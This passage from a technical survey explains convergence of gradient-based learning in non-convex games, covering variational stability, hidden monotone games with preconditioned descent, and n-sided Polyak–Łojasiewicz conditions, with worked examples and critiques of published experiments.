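If the bias shrinks like 1/t^b and the signal grows at most like t^s, Mertikopoulos and colleagues require β + b > 1 and β − s > 1/2. These are the earlier conditions on Σγₜ‖bₜ‖ and Σγₜ², with the second now accounting for the signal's growth. For the extra-gradient method they reduce to β > 1/2, as for gradient play. One-point learning requires p to be between 1 − β and β − 1/2, which is possible only if β > 3/4. If β = 0.8, p must be between 0.2 and 0.3.

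Under these conditions, and a regularity condition on the regulariser, every method in the table converges with probability one to a globally stable equilibrium. The methods converge to a locally stable equilibrium with probability at least 1 − η from any starting point in a neighbourhood that does not depend on η. Only the scale of the steps depends on η. For unbiased signals it is proportional to √η, so a failure probability a hundred times smaller requires steps ten times smaller. These results also cover unbounded action sets.

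Mertikopoulos and colleagues allow the target to be any set that has an energy function, meaning a smooth function that is zero only on the set and decreases along the continuous-time path everywhere else nearby. A variationally stable equilibrium is one such target, and its energy function is the Fenchel coupling, rescaled where it is large.

### An application to stochastic games

Etesami's *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (October 2026) applied variational stability to players whose actions also change a state. Each player moves through its own finite set of states, with unknown transition probabilities that depend only on its own state and action. A player's cost may depend on everyone's states and actions, but the player observes only its own state, action and cost.

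A player's occupancy measure is the long-run share of time it spends in each state–action pair. Each player's average cost is linear in its own occupancy measure, so the game becomes a static game in which players choose occupancy measures. In every round, each player makes one observation, estimates its gradient and takes a mirror-descent step. It also keeps a confidence set for its transition probabilities, which it updates whenever the count of some state–action pair reaches a new power of two.

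For arbitrary costs, Etesami shows that each player's average regret after T rounds is at most roughly a constant times 1/√T. Regret here is how much lower the player's average cost would have been under the best fixed policy. The distribution of play is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain much on average by committing in advance to a single policy. If the game has a globally stable equilibrium and the step size at round t is 1/t^a, with a above 1/2 and up to 1, the policies themselves converge with high probability to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is approximate because each player must keep trying every action with some minimum frequency, and the error vanishes as that minimum goes to zero.

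The proof tracks the squared distance to equilibrium. Uncertainty about the transition probabilities acts as a bias of order √(log t / t). The sum of these biases, each multiplied by the step size 1/t^a, is finite because a > 1/2. Updating the confidence sets also causes jumps, and Etesami shows that their sizes have a finite sum.

The stability assumption is strong in this setting. Because each player's cost is linear in its own occupancy measure, the assumption implies that any player who deviates alone from equilibrium does strictly worse. A linear function on a polytope has a unique minimum only at a corner, so the equilibrium must be at a corner of each player's set. The assumption therefore excludes games in which players need to randomise beyond the required minimum. Mertikopoulos and colleagues give the same limit for finite games, where a profile is variationally stable exactly when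 it is a strict Nash equilibrium, in which every player has a single best response.

### Checking the condition

Checking variational stability directly requires knowing the equilibrium x*, because x* appears in the inequality. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour describe this as the trade-off for avoiding monotonicity, which is a property of the gradients alone. The theorems can thus guarantee that players who do not know the equilibrium will find it, but the analyst who applies the theorems usually needs to know it.

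Checking global stability can be intractable even when x* is known. Suppose a single player's cost c is a polynomial whose terms all have degree four. Then F(x)·x = 4c(x), so the origin is globally stable exactly when c is never negative, which is NP-hard to decide in general. The sine game is easy to check only because its coupling terms cancel, leaving two functions of one variable each. If the coupling terms were axy and bxy, the bound of 0.69 would still prove stability for |a + b| < 1.38, but larger sums would require examining both variables together.

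Second derivatives give a simpler local test. Mertikopoulos and Zhou show that a Nash equilibrium is locally stable if S, the symmetric part of the Jacobian, is positive definite there in all feasible directions. If S is positive definite at every profile, the equilibrium is globally stable, and checking this does not require knowing where the equilibrium is. But this global condition also makes the game monotone and every cost convex, so it never applies to a non-convex game. For example, the sine game fails it because S equals −4 times the identity matrix at (π/2, π/2), even though the origin is globally stable.

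The second-derivative test can fail in standard economic models. Mertikopoulos and Zhou consider firms that choose how much of the same good to produce, where each firm's output lowers the price at its own rate. When they drew these rates at random between 0 and 1, the test succeeded in 65% to 75% of markets with 2 to 100 firms. A failed test does not prove instability, since the inequality may still hold at every profile, or hold with a differently weighted distance.

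## Games that become convex after a change of variables

Some games are non-convex only because of the variables that the players adjust. Each player tunes parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, that determine a strategy, such as a probability of bidding. The game can be monotone in the strategies even though no player's cost is convex in that player's parameters. *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) gives a learning rule for such games.

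Each player i has a parameter vector θᵢ, which a smooth map χᵢ turns into a latent strategy zᵢ = χᵢ(θᵢ). Player i's cost ℓᵢ(z₁, …, z_N) depends on the parameters only through the latent strategies. The game is called hidden monotone if the game in the latent strategies is monotone.

Generative adversarial networks are the standard example. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) shows that the objective of the f-GAN, a common type, is linear in one network's output and concave in the other's, but has neither property in the networks' weights. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) also lists policy optimisation, supply chains and revenue management as areas with hidden convexity.

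### One player and one parameter

Suppose a single player has latent cost ℓ(z) = (z − ½)² and z = tanh θ, which lies between −1 and 1. The cost L(θ) = (tanh θ − ½)² has its minimum at θ ≈ 0.55 and flattens out on both sides, so it is not convex in θ.

By the chain rule, L′(θ) = ℓ′(z)χ′(θ). Plain gradient play in continuous time moves θ at speed −ℓ′(z)χ′(θ). Since z moves χ′(θ) times as fast as θ,

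dz/dt = −χ′(θ)²ℓ′(z).

The slope of the map enters twice, once when the player measures its gradient and again when the change in θ becomes a change in z. Dividing the gradient by χ′(θ)² removes both factors:

dθ/dt = −L′(θ)/χ′(θ)² = −ℓ′(z)/χ′(θ), and so dz/dt = −ℓ′(z).

The latent strategy now moves as if the player were descending the convex cost ℓ directly.

At θ = 3, z is 0.995, ℓ′(z) is 0.990 and χ′(θ) = 1 − z² is 0.0099. Plain gradient play lowers z at a rate of about 0.0001, and the preconditioned rule lowers it at 0.99, about 10,000 times as fast. From there, plain play takes about 57 units of time to come within 0.01 of the optimum z = ½, including 50 to lower z from 0.995 to 0.9, while the preconditioned rule takes about 2 in total.

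### Distortion between players

With several players, a flat stretch of one player's map also changes the direction of play. Suppose two players have latent costs u²/2 + 4uv and v²/2 − 4uv, with u = tanh θ₁ and v = tanh θ₂. The latent game is monotone with its equilibrium at the origin, and latent gradient play always moves closer to the origin because the coupling terms cancel.

At θ = (3, 0.5), player 1 barely moves because it is on a flat stretch, while player 2 moves at about 60% of its latent speed. The coupling terms no longer cancel, so half the squared latent distance from equilibrium rises at a rate of about 1.0, whereas under the preconditioned rule it would fall at a rate of 1.2. The game is also not variationally stable in the parameters under Euclidean distance, since the inner product of the own-gradient field and θ is −1.3 at this profile.

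Plain gradient play can still converge in continuous time. When each player has one parameter, and χᵢ′ is never zero, measure progress by

E = Σᵢ ∫ (s − zᵢ*)/wᵢ(s) ds, with s running from zᵢ* to zᵢ,

where wᵢ(s) is the value of χᵢ′² at the parameter that produces s. The weights cancel when E is differentiated along plain play, and E falls at the rate G(z)·(z − z*), where G is the own-gradient field of the latent game. In the two-player example E therefore falls everywhere except at equilibrium, and play converges. The 2021 work proved convergence of this kind for two players with strictly convex–concave latent games, from all starts that meet a genericity condition. The price of the flat stretches is speed. In the one-player example, E is about 24 at θ = 3 and falls at a rate of only 0.49, which accounts for the 50 units of time.

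### Preconditioned hidden gradient descent

Sakos and colleagues extend the division by χ′² to any number of players, parameters and latent variables. In every round t, each player

1. computes Jᵢ, the matrix of derivatives of its latent strategy with respect to its parameters;
2. receives Vᵢ, a possibly noisy gradient of its own cost in its own parameters;
3. replaces θᵢ with θᵢ − γₜ(JᵢᵀJᵢ)⁺Vᵢ, where γₜ is the step size.

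The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions it does not map to zero. Without noise, Vᵢ = JᵢᵀGᵢ, and the step is the shortest change in θᵢ that moves the latent strategy by −γₜGᵢ to first order. This works if the rows of Jᵢ are linearly independent, so that for every latent direction, some change in the parameters moves the strategy that way. Under the same condition, the gradient in the parameters is zero only if the gradient in the latent game is zero, so first-order equilibria of the game in θ are Nash equilibria.

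Sakos and colleagues track half the squared latent distance to equilibrium. It obeys nearly the same one-round inequality as gradient play in a monotone game, with an additional error of order γₜ² from the curvature of the map. They assume that the singular values of every Jᵢ, the factors by which it stretches different directions, stay between two positive constants σ_min and σ_max. They also assume unbiased gradients with a bounded mean square. They prove three rates:

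- **Monotone latent game, noisy gradients.** With steps proportional to 1/√t, the average latent strategy approaches equilibrium at a rate of log t/√t, measured by a gap function. To play this average, the players would have to find parameters that produce it, which is generally hard.
- **Strongly monotone latent game, noisy gradients.** Here (G(x) − G(y))·(x − y) ≥ μ‖x − y‖² for some μ > 0. With steps γ/t and γ > 1/(2μ), the expected squared latent distance of the strategies actually played shrinks like 1/t.
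- **Strongly monotone latent game, exact gradients.** With a small enough constant step, the squared distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round.

Up to logarithms, these are the rates for games that are monotone in the players' own variables.

The effect of noise depends on where it enters. If a player estimates its latent cost from a random sample, such as a batch of data, the noise passes through Jᵢᵀ along with the signal, and preconditioning restores both to their latent size. But if noise is added to the measured gradient in θ, the update magnifies it by 1/χ′(θ) in the latent strategy. In the tanh example at θ = 3, noise of standard deviation 0.01 becomes latent noise of standard deviation about 1, as large as the latent slope.

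Bias is worse on a flat stretch. The true slope at θ = 3 is 0.0098. If a player estimates every slope 0.02 too low, it sees a negative slope there and moves θ further out under either rule, but the preconditioned rule moves it 10,000 times as fast. The theorems do not cover this case, because they assume unbiased gradients.

### The experiments

Sakos and colleagues compared their rule with plain gradient descent in four games, using a step size of 0.01. A small network with fixed random weights mapped each player's parameters to a mixed strategy. A quadratic penalty of strength μ pulled each player towards its equilibrium strategy and made the latent game strongly monotone.

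| Game | Players | Parameters per player | Hidden units | μ | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | converged, but erratically and more slowly |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | erratic and much slower |
| Shapley's game | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | results varied widely between runs |
| El Farol bar | 30 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | stayed at a constant distance from equilibrium |

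Shapley's game has three strategies per player and is not zero-sum. In the El Farol game, each player chooses the probability of visiting a bar that is worth visiting only when it is not crowded. The preconditioned rule converged exponentially in all four games, and the last three comparisons used 100 random runs each. Sakos and colleagues interpret the plain method's constant distance in the El Farol game as a sign of cycling, though stalling on a flat part of the map could also keep the distance constant.

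These tests favour the method. The penalty is centred on the equilibrium, so the designer had to know it in advance. The networks have no bias terms, so θ = 0 always produces the equilibrium. Each player adjusted at most five network inputs, not the network's weights. The exponential convergence at a constant step size implies that the gradients were exact, so the experiments do not test the theorems about noise.

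### Maps that are flat, singular or too small

The assumptions behind the theorems of Sakos and colleagues cannot all hold at once. The theorems assume that the singular values of the map's Jacobian stay between two positive bounds everywhere, and the proofs also use a bounded set of latent strategies. D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, prove that a smooth map with such singular values must have an unbounded range. For example, with one parameter, a function whose slope always exceeds σ_min > 0 grows without limit. Maps that output probabilities, including the sigmoid and softmax functions in the four experiments, therefore violate the assumptions.

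The guarantee can still hold locally. In the tanh example with exact gradients and small enough steps, play that starts at θ = 3 never moves farther from the optimum, so χ′(θ) stays above 0.0098. But the step size the proof allows shrinks at least as fast as σ_min⁴, which is about 10⁻⁸ here, although the rule converges with a step of 0.01.

The update rule does not converge with a step of 0.1. The first update moves θ from 3 to −7.04, where the map is so flat that the next update sends θ to about 97,000. The rule divides by the slope at the current point, but a long step can land where the slope is very different.

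Other failures come from the map itself:

- **Critical points.** The map z = θ³ reaches every number but has zero slope at θ = 0. With the latent cost (z − ½)², plain gradient play that starts at θ = −1 slows down and never gets past 0. In continuous time the preconditioned rule passes through, but a discrete step of 0.01 from θ = −0.01 lands at θ ≈ 33, where z is about 37,000.
- **Too few parameters.** Suppose one parameter produces two latent variables, z = (θ, θ²), and the cost is the squared distance from (0, 1). This is convex in z, but it equals θ⁴ − θ² + 1, which has two minima and a peak at θ = 0. The slope is zero at the peak, so both rules stay there if they start there.
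- **Equilibria outside the range.** If the target in the tanh example is 2 instead of ½, the best latent strategy is 1, which no finite θ produces. From θ = 0, the preconditioned flow carries θ to infinity by time 0.35. D'Orazio and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the latent solution lies in the interior of the range.

### Fitting the latent step

D'Orazio and colleagues replace the division by the slope with a small fitting problem. Each round, the players compute the target z − ηG(z), which is one latent gradient step of size η, and then adjust their parameters until their latent strategies are close to it. In the tanh example with η = 0.1 and θ = 3, the target is 0.896, which θ = 1.45 produces. Preconditioned hidden gradient descent amounts to replacing tanh with its tangent at θ = 3 and solving for the same target, which gives θ = −7.04.

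The players can use any optimiser for the fitting problem and need not solve it fully. Let α² be the share of the removable squared error that remains after fitting. If G is L-Lipschitz in z and μ-strongly monotone, the latent strategies converge geometrically whenever α < μ/L and η is small enough. For a single player minimising a smooth cost, any α below 1 is enough.

The stricter limit for games is necessary. D'Orazio and colleagues take the function x²/2 + xy − y²/2, which one player minimises over x and the other maximises over y. If the fitting errors remove the players' own quadratic terms from each step, what remains is gradient play on xy, which spirals outwards at every step size. The error is 1/√2 times as long as the intended step, so α = 1/√2. This equals μ/L in this game, so the theorem's limit is exact.

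In the regularised matching pennies game, μ/L is about 0.18, so the guarantee requires fitting to remove about 97% of the removable error in each round. The experiments did not need such accurate fitting, as ten gradient steps per round left more error than a hundred but reached equilibrium faster. When D'Orazio and colleagues multiplied the step size by ten, preconditioned descent diverged, while a damped version with several fitting steps converged. Some of this divergence may come from the latent game, where even exact gradient steps spiral outwards when the step size exceeds about 0.09.

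Another variant, Levenberg–Marquardt, adds a constant λ to the squared slope before dividing. It was the fastest method on matching pennies. In the tanh example with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it takes a small, safe step from θ = 3 to 2.90.

For noisy gradients, D'Orazio and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Their theorem also assumes that the latent strategies fill the whole space and that α is below √(ημ), so a smaller step size η requires a more accurate fit.

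### Players who do not know the map

Preconditioning and fitting both require each player to know and differentiate its own map, but not to invert it or know anyone else's. A player that trains its own network can do this easily, because standard software computes the derivatives. But if the player doesn't know the map, as when a firm doesn't know how its spending affects its reputation, plain gradient descent may be the only option.

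*Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies one learner whose costs may change every round but are convex after an unknown one-to-one change of variables. It shows that gradient descent has regret of order √T over T rounds under smoothness conditions and one further condition. The further condition is that the matrix M = (JJᵀ)⁻¹, written as a function of z, is the matrix of second derivatives of some function R. This improves an earlier bound of order T^(2/3) and matches the best possible rate for convex costs. If the learner sees only its cost, the bound is of order T^(3/4).

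In one dimension such an R always exists and yields the quantity E above, but in several dimensions it may not exist. Barakat and colleagues give a smooth map from the unit square to itself for which M is not a matrix of second derivatives, although JJᵀ is never close to singular. An adversary that knows the map can choose linear latent costs that drive the learner around a small square forever. Each circuit adds regret proportional to the number of rounds it takes, so the average regret does not shrink, even with steps of order 1/√T. It is not known whether some other algorithm could succeed without knowing the map.

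Low regret is also weaker than convergence, because it guarantees only that the players' average latent strategies approach equilibrium, as in other zero-sum games with convex costs.

### Wide networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, object that real networks do not keep their singular values away from zero during training. They prove, rather than assume, that the singular values stay away from zero when two players train networks with one hidden layer. The latent game is zero-sum, with a strongly convex cost for each player and a bilinear coupling, and they assume it has an equilibrium in the weights. The players start from random normal weights and take turns making plain gradient steps.

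With high probability, a wide enough network has singular values well above zero at a random start, and they stay well above zero within some distance of it. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the total length of the path of play is less than this distance. The players therefore never reach the region where the map degenerates, and they converge exponentially fast to equilibrium without preconditioning.

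The required width is of order n³/d, up to constants and logarithms, for n training examples with d features each. With 1,000 examples and 100 features, that is about 10 million hidden units. The comparable requirement for minimising a single loss grows only like n. The argument relies on choosing a starting point that is already fairly close to equilibrium, and it does not cover the deep networks common in practice.

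They prove a similar theorem for players who adjust the inputs of fixed random networks, as in the experiments of Sakos and colleagues. The theorem requires at least 256 times as many hidden units as the larger of the input and output dimensions. The networks in the rock-paper-scissors game have five inputs and four hidden units, so they would need at least 1,280 hidden units to meet this requirement.

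## Games in which a zero gradient implies a best response

In hidden monotone games, a player whose gradient is zero is playing a best response, because its cost is convex after a change of variables. Linear-quadratic games also have this property. An inequality from single-player optimisation directly implies this property and also bounds how much a player with a small gradient can gain by changing its strategy.

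### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

A function f satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality if there is a constant μ > 0 such that

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − min f) for every x.

Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz both published in 1963 on what is now called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ½‖∇f‖² ≥ μ(f − min f) with μ > 0. Under this condition, f is at its minimum wherever its gradient is zero and close to its minimum wherever its gradient is small. For example, if μ = ½ and the gradient has length 0.1, f is at most 0.01 above its minimum.

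If the gradient of such a function changes by at most L times the distance moved, gradient descent with step size 1/L shrinks the excess f(x) − min f geometrically. Each step lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), which by the inequality is at least a fraction μ/L of the excess.

Strongly convex functions satisfy the inequality, but convexity is neither sufficient nor necessary. The function x⁴ is convex but violates it near 0, where its squared slope, 16x⁶, is smaller than any fixed positive multiple of x⁴. The function x² + 3 sin²x from the sine game is not convex, yet it satisfies the inequality with μ = 0.17. Mourrat (2026) proves in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* that a smooth, non-constant function of one variable on a closed interval satisfies the inequality exactly when it curves strictly upwards wherever its slope is zero.

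Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, extend the inequality to games. A game satisfies the n-sided PL condition if, for every player i and every profile x,

‖∇ᵢcᵢ(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(cᵢ(x) − min over z of cᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ)).

Each player's cost must satisfy the inequality in the player's own action, whatever the others do. Actions can be any real vectors, and each player is assumed always to have a best response. At a first-order equilibrium, the left-hand side of each player's inequality is zero, so no player can gain from any deviation, however large. The first-order equilibria are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria.

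The sine game fails this condition. Player 1's slope is 2x + 3 sin 2x + y, which has one zero if |y| is below 1.54 and three if |y| is between 1.54 and 4. The middle zero is a local maximum of player 1's cost. Replacing the coupling terms xy and −xy with 0.3xy and −0.3xy leaves the slope with only one zero for every y in [−4, 4], and the condition holds on that interval.

The saddle game, with costs x²/2 + xy and y²/2 + 4xy, satisfies the n-sided condition with μ = 1, yet its only equilibrium repels gradient play. In the sine game, gradient play converges to the equilibrium from every starting point. Therefore, neither variational stability nor the n-sided condition implies the other.

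Games that satisfy this condition can also have several equilibria with different costs. In an example from Chao and Etesami, one player chooses x, the other chooses y, and both minimize (x − 1)²(y + 1)² + (x + 1)²(y − 1)². The Nash equilibria are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the cost is 0, and the origin, where it is 2. The origin is a saddle point, since neither player can lower the cost alone but they can lower it by moving together along the line x = y.

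### Zero-sum games that satisfy the condition and still cycle

In a zero-sum game where player 1 minimises f(x, y) and player 2 maximises it, the n-sided condition becomes the two-sided PL condition, which Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020) introduced in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*. They study alternating updates, in which player 1 takes a gradient step and player 2 then takes one using the new x.

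Their proof tracks the function g(x) = max over y of f(x, y), which is player 1's cost when player 2 plays a best response. Under the two-sided condition, g also satisfies the PL inequality. If player 2 stays close to a best response, player 1's gradient is close to the gradient of g, so player 1 in effect descends g. To keep player 2 close, the theorem assumes that player 2's step size is at least 18(l/μ₂)² times player 1's, where l is the Lipschitz constant of the gradients and μ₂ is player 2's PL constant. With suitable constant step sizes, play then converges geometrically to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point.

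The guaranteed rate can be very slow. Yang and colleagues test f = x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y, which has PL constants 1/16 and 1/11. Since l is at least 28, the theorem's progress measure may take more than a billion rounds to fall by a factor of 2.7. In simulation, play converged quickly, but this game is easy because each player's best response is 0 whatever the other does.

If the gradients have measurement noise of bounded variance, the method with constant steps still reaches a neighbourhood of the equilibria. Smaller steps shrink this neighbourhood but slow the approach. With steps proportional to 1/t, the expected error goes to zero at a rate of 1/t.

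Gradient play can fail to converge when the players move at the same speed. Mourrat constructs a zero-sum game on [−1, 1]² that satisfies the two-sided condition and has a single equilibrium, at the origin. When both players follow their gradients in continuous time at the same speed, play from an open set of starting points circles the origin forever.

Near the origin, f is (γ/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y² with γ ≈ 0.25, so play there spirals inwards. Farther out, Mourrat bends f until the players' motion preserves u⁴ + v⁴, where u and v are the coordinates x and y rotated by 22.5 degrees. Play then returns to where it started. The bending never gives either player's slope a second zero, so the PL condition still holds. Play also cycles in a modified example where f is strongly convex in x. Mourrat proves these results only for continuous time but expects them to hold for discrete steps too.

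In zero-sum games with one variable per player, the two-sided condition guarantees that the equilibrium attracts nearby starting points, because both costs must curve strictly upwards there. Even this local guarantee fails in general games, and the saddle game is a counterexample.

### The gap between current costs and best-response costs

With more players or unrelated costs, no single function plays the role of g. Chao and Etesami measure progress by adding up what each player could gain by deviating alone:

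W(x) = Σᵢ [cᵢ(x) − min over z of cᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ)].

They write this gap as F − G_F, the total cost minus the total at individual best responses (their F is not the own-gradient field). The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. With F as the own-gradient field, the n-sided condition and the Lipschitz constant L bound the gap from both sides:

‖F(x)‖²/(2L) ≤ W(x) ≤ ‖F(x)‖²/(2μ).

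A player who sees its own gradient can therefore estimate its own part of the gap without computing a best response.

A small gap does not always mean an equilibrium is near. Chao and Etesami consider two players who choose x and y and both minimize (x + y)² + exp(−1/(x − y)²), where the second term counts as zero when x = y. The only equilibrium is the origin. At (0.1, −0.1) each player's slope has magnitude about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so play barely moves, although it is 0.14 from the equilibrium.

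The n-sided condition also does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Suppose player 1 minimizes ½(x − y)² and player 2 minimizes ½(y − x − 1)². Player 1 wants to match player 2, who wants to stay one unit ahead. Both costs satisfy the PL inequality with μ = 1, but the two players can never both be playing a best response. The gap never falls below ¼, and under gradient play both actions grow without bound. Chao and Etesami therefore assume that at least one equilibrium exists.

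### Random block coordinate descent

The simplest algorithm they study is random block coordinate descent. In each round, one of the n players, chosen at random, takes one gradient step of size α on its own cost while the others keep their strategies fixed.

Whether this lowers the gap depends on a further condition. Write gᵢ for player i's gradient of its own cost and sᵢ for the gradient, in player i's action, of the other players' gaps. The vector sᵢ measures the side effects of player i's moves. The gradient of W in player i's action is then gᵢ + sᵢ. Chao and Etesami require a constant κ < 1 such that, at every profile,

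−Σᵢ gᵢ·sᵢ ≤ κ Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖².

Side effects undo at most a fraction κ < 1 of the progress that players make on their own costs. Equivalently, F·∇W ≥ (1 − κ)‖F‖², so a small step against the players' own gradients F also reduces the gap W.

The proof uses the fact that ∇W is Lipschitz with constant n(L + L′), where L′ = L + L²/μ. Averaged over the choice of player, one round changes the gap by at most

−(α/n)(1 − κ)‖F‖² + (α²/2)(L + L′)‖F‖².

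If α is at most (1 − κ)/(n(L + L′)), the second term cancels at most half of the first. Since ‖F‖² ≥ 2μW, the expected gap shrinks each round by at least the factor

1 − (1 − κ)μα/n.

Chao and Etesami's printed theorem has 2 in place of n. This makes no difference for two players, but with more players the printed rate is faster than the proof supports.

Consider the game with costs c₁ = x² + y² and c₂ = (x + y)². Player 1's best response is 0 and player 2's is −x, so the gap is

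W = x² + (x + y)².

The own-gradients are g₁ = 2x and g₂ = 2(x + y). The gradient of W is (g₁ + g₂, g₂), so F·∇W = g₁² + g₁g₂ + g₂². This is at least ½(g₁² + g₂²), with equality when g₁ = −g₂, so κ = ½.

Here μ = 2, L = 4 and L′ = 12, so the theorem allows steps up to 1/64 and guarantees that the expected gap is multiplied by at most 1 − 1/128 each round. Under this bound, reducing the gap a hundredfold could take about 590 rounds. Much larger steps also work in this game. With α = ½ each move is a full best response, and play reaches the equilibrium as soon as player 2 has moved after player 1, which takes four rounds on average.

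In the saddle game, the same calculation gives

W = ½(x + y)² + ½(4x + y)²,

with g₁ = x + y and g₂ = 4x + y. Now F·∇W = g₁² + 5g₁g₂ + g₂², which falls to −1.5 times ‖F‖² when g₁ = −g₂. The best constant is κ = 2.5, so the theorem does not apply. The algorithm does fail, since each round multiplies the average deviation along the unstable direction (1, −2) by 1 + α/2.

In a quadratic game with two players and one variable each, if both costs have curvature a in the player's own action, and k₁ and k₂ are the rates at which each player's slope changes with the other's action, then κ = |k₁ + k₂|/(2a). This is below 1 exactly when the symmetric part of the Jacobian is positive definite, which makes the game monotone. Among these games, the theorem therefore covers only monotone ones.

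Gradient play can also converge to an equilibrium when the condition fails, as in the game with costs x²/2 and y²/2 + 10xy, where κ = 5. The condition is useful for games with non-convex costs and weak coupling. If players do not affect each other's costs, the side effects are zero and κ = 0 whatever the shape of the costs.

### The adaptive algorithm

When side effects are too strong, Chao and Etesami correct the step for them. The chosen player moves against gᵢ + m·sᵢ instead of gᵢ. Setting m = 0 gives the plain method, and m = 1 gives descent on the gap itself. To choose m, the algorithm computes three numbers in every round:

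- A = −Σᵢ gᵢ·sᵢ, the extent to which side effects oppose the players' own progress;
- B = Σᵢ ‖sᵢ‖², the size of the side effects;
- D = Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖², the size of the own-gradients.

With settings γ between 0 and 1 and C > 0, it then applies the first rule that fits:

1. If A ≤ γD, set m = 0. The inequality with κ = γ holds at this profile, so an ordinary gradient step lowers the gap.
2. If (B − A)² ≥ CA², set m = 2 − A/B.
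3. Otherwise, set m = 1.

The rate at which the gap falls explains the unusual formula in case 2. To first order, the gap decreases on average by α/n times (g + ms)·(g + s) per round, where g and s collect all players' vectors. With m = 1 this product is ‖∇W‖², which can be nearly zero far from any equilibrium. With m = 2 − A/B it is ‖∇W‖² + (B − A)²/B, and the test for case 2 keeps the extra term from becoming small relative to D.

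The expected gap therefore shrinks geometrically in cases 1 and 2. In case 3 the theorem guarantees only that it does not grow. If the gap also satisfies a weaker form of the PL inequality, ‖∇W‖^θ ≥ (2ν)^(θ/2) W for some ν > 0 and some θ from 1 up to 2, then over k consecutive rounds in case 3 it falls like 1/k^(θ/(2−θ)), which is 1/k when θ = 1. The extra assumption rules out profiles where the gap is positive but its gradient is zero, where descent on the gap would stall.

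Chao and Etesami show that case 3 becomes rare as γ approaches 1 and C approaches 0, and that any profiles left in it have gaps close to zero. But the permitted step is proportional to 1 − γ in case 1 and to C in case 2, so settings that nearly eliminate case 3 also slow the algorithm.

In the saddle game, B is at least 1.6 times A wherever A is positive. If C is at most 0.36, case 3 never occurs, and the expected gap falls geometrically from every starting point. The guaranteed rate is slow, however. With C = 0.36, case 2 allows α ≈ 0.003 and may need about 34,000 rounds to reduce the gap by a factor of 100. Convergence is much faster if both players descend the gap at once. The gap's Hessian has eigenvalues of about 18.5 and 0.49, so steps of 0.1 are stable and reduce the gap by a factor of 100 in about 46 rounds.

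From (1, −2), one such step leads to (0.3, −2.1) and lowers the gap from 2.5 to 2.03. Player 1's slope at (1, −2) is −1, so a selfish player would raise x. The algorithm instead lowers x to 0.3 because this brings player 2 closer to a best response. If player 2 stays at −2, the change raises player 1's own cost from −1.5 to about −0.56. Cooperating players can use the algorithm to compute an equilibrium, but self-interested players would have a reason to abandon it on the way.

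### Approximating the best responses

Computing the side effects requires the gradient of every player's best-response cost. At a best response, the slope of a player's cost in its own strategy is zero, so a small change in the response has no first-order effect on that cost. The gradient of the total best-response cost is therefore the sum, over players j, of the full gradient of cⱼ at the profile where only j has switched to its best response.

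Chao and Etesami approximate the best responses with a subroutine. Each player j starts from its current action and takes T′ gradient steps of size β ≤ 1/L on its own cost while the others stay fixed. By the PL inequality, each step shrinks j's remaining excess cost by at least the factor 1 − μβ. To make the squared error in the total gradient at most δ‖F(x)‖², it is enough that

T′ ≥ log(nL²/(μ²δ)) / log(1/(1 − μβ)).

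In the saddle game with δ = 0.01, which allows an error of 10% of the length of F, this is 34 steps per player.

The error behaves like bias, but it is harmless in cases 1 and 2 because it is proportional to ‖F(x)‖ and so vanishes at the equilibrium. The number of inner steps need not grow as play approaches the equilibrium. In case 3, the proof also limits the step size by the ratio of ‖∇W‖ to ‖F‖, so the permitted step shrinks where the gap is nearly flat.

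### The experiments

Chao and Etesami compared the adaptive algorithm with plain random block coordinate descent and with a version that always uses m = 1, on three kinds of games.

The first resembles the saddle game. Player 1 chooses x to minimize (x − 1)² + 4(x + 0.1 cos x)y + (y + 0.1 sin y)², and player 2 chooses y to minimize (x − 1)² + 4(x − 0.1 cos x)y + (y − 0.1 sin y)². The equilibrium, near (−0.13, 0.56), is a saddle that repels gradient play. Over 300 rounds, the adaptive algorithm approached it at a geometric rate from all the starts tried, while the plain method failed. This is good evidence that the correction works at a saddle, but weaker evidence about non-convexity, because each player's objective is convex in that player's own action as long as |y| is below 5. For larger |y| the n-sided condition can fail. At y = 10, for example, the slope of player 1's objective in x has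 three zeros.

The second test ran for 500 rounds on Cournot competition, as in the two-firm example. Chao and Etesami used a price of a − bQ in one version and a − bQ² in the other, where Q is total output. The adaptive algorithm converged faster and more steadily than both alternatives. The players' costs are also convex for non-negative quantities if production costs are convex, so the test measures speed in a fairly easy game.

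Linear-quadratic games are the most relevant application, because their costs are not convex. They satisfy the n-sided condition if the policies stay in a bounded set and the starting states vary in every direction. No κ below 1 can hold around an equilibrium that repels policy gradient, because the gap would then have to shrink as play moves away from the equilibrium. One of the games in which Mazumdar and colleagues found cycles has such an equilibrium. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06, and the two negative ones make the equilibrium repel policy gradient.

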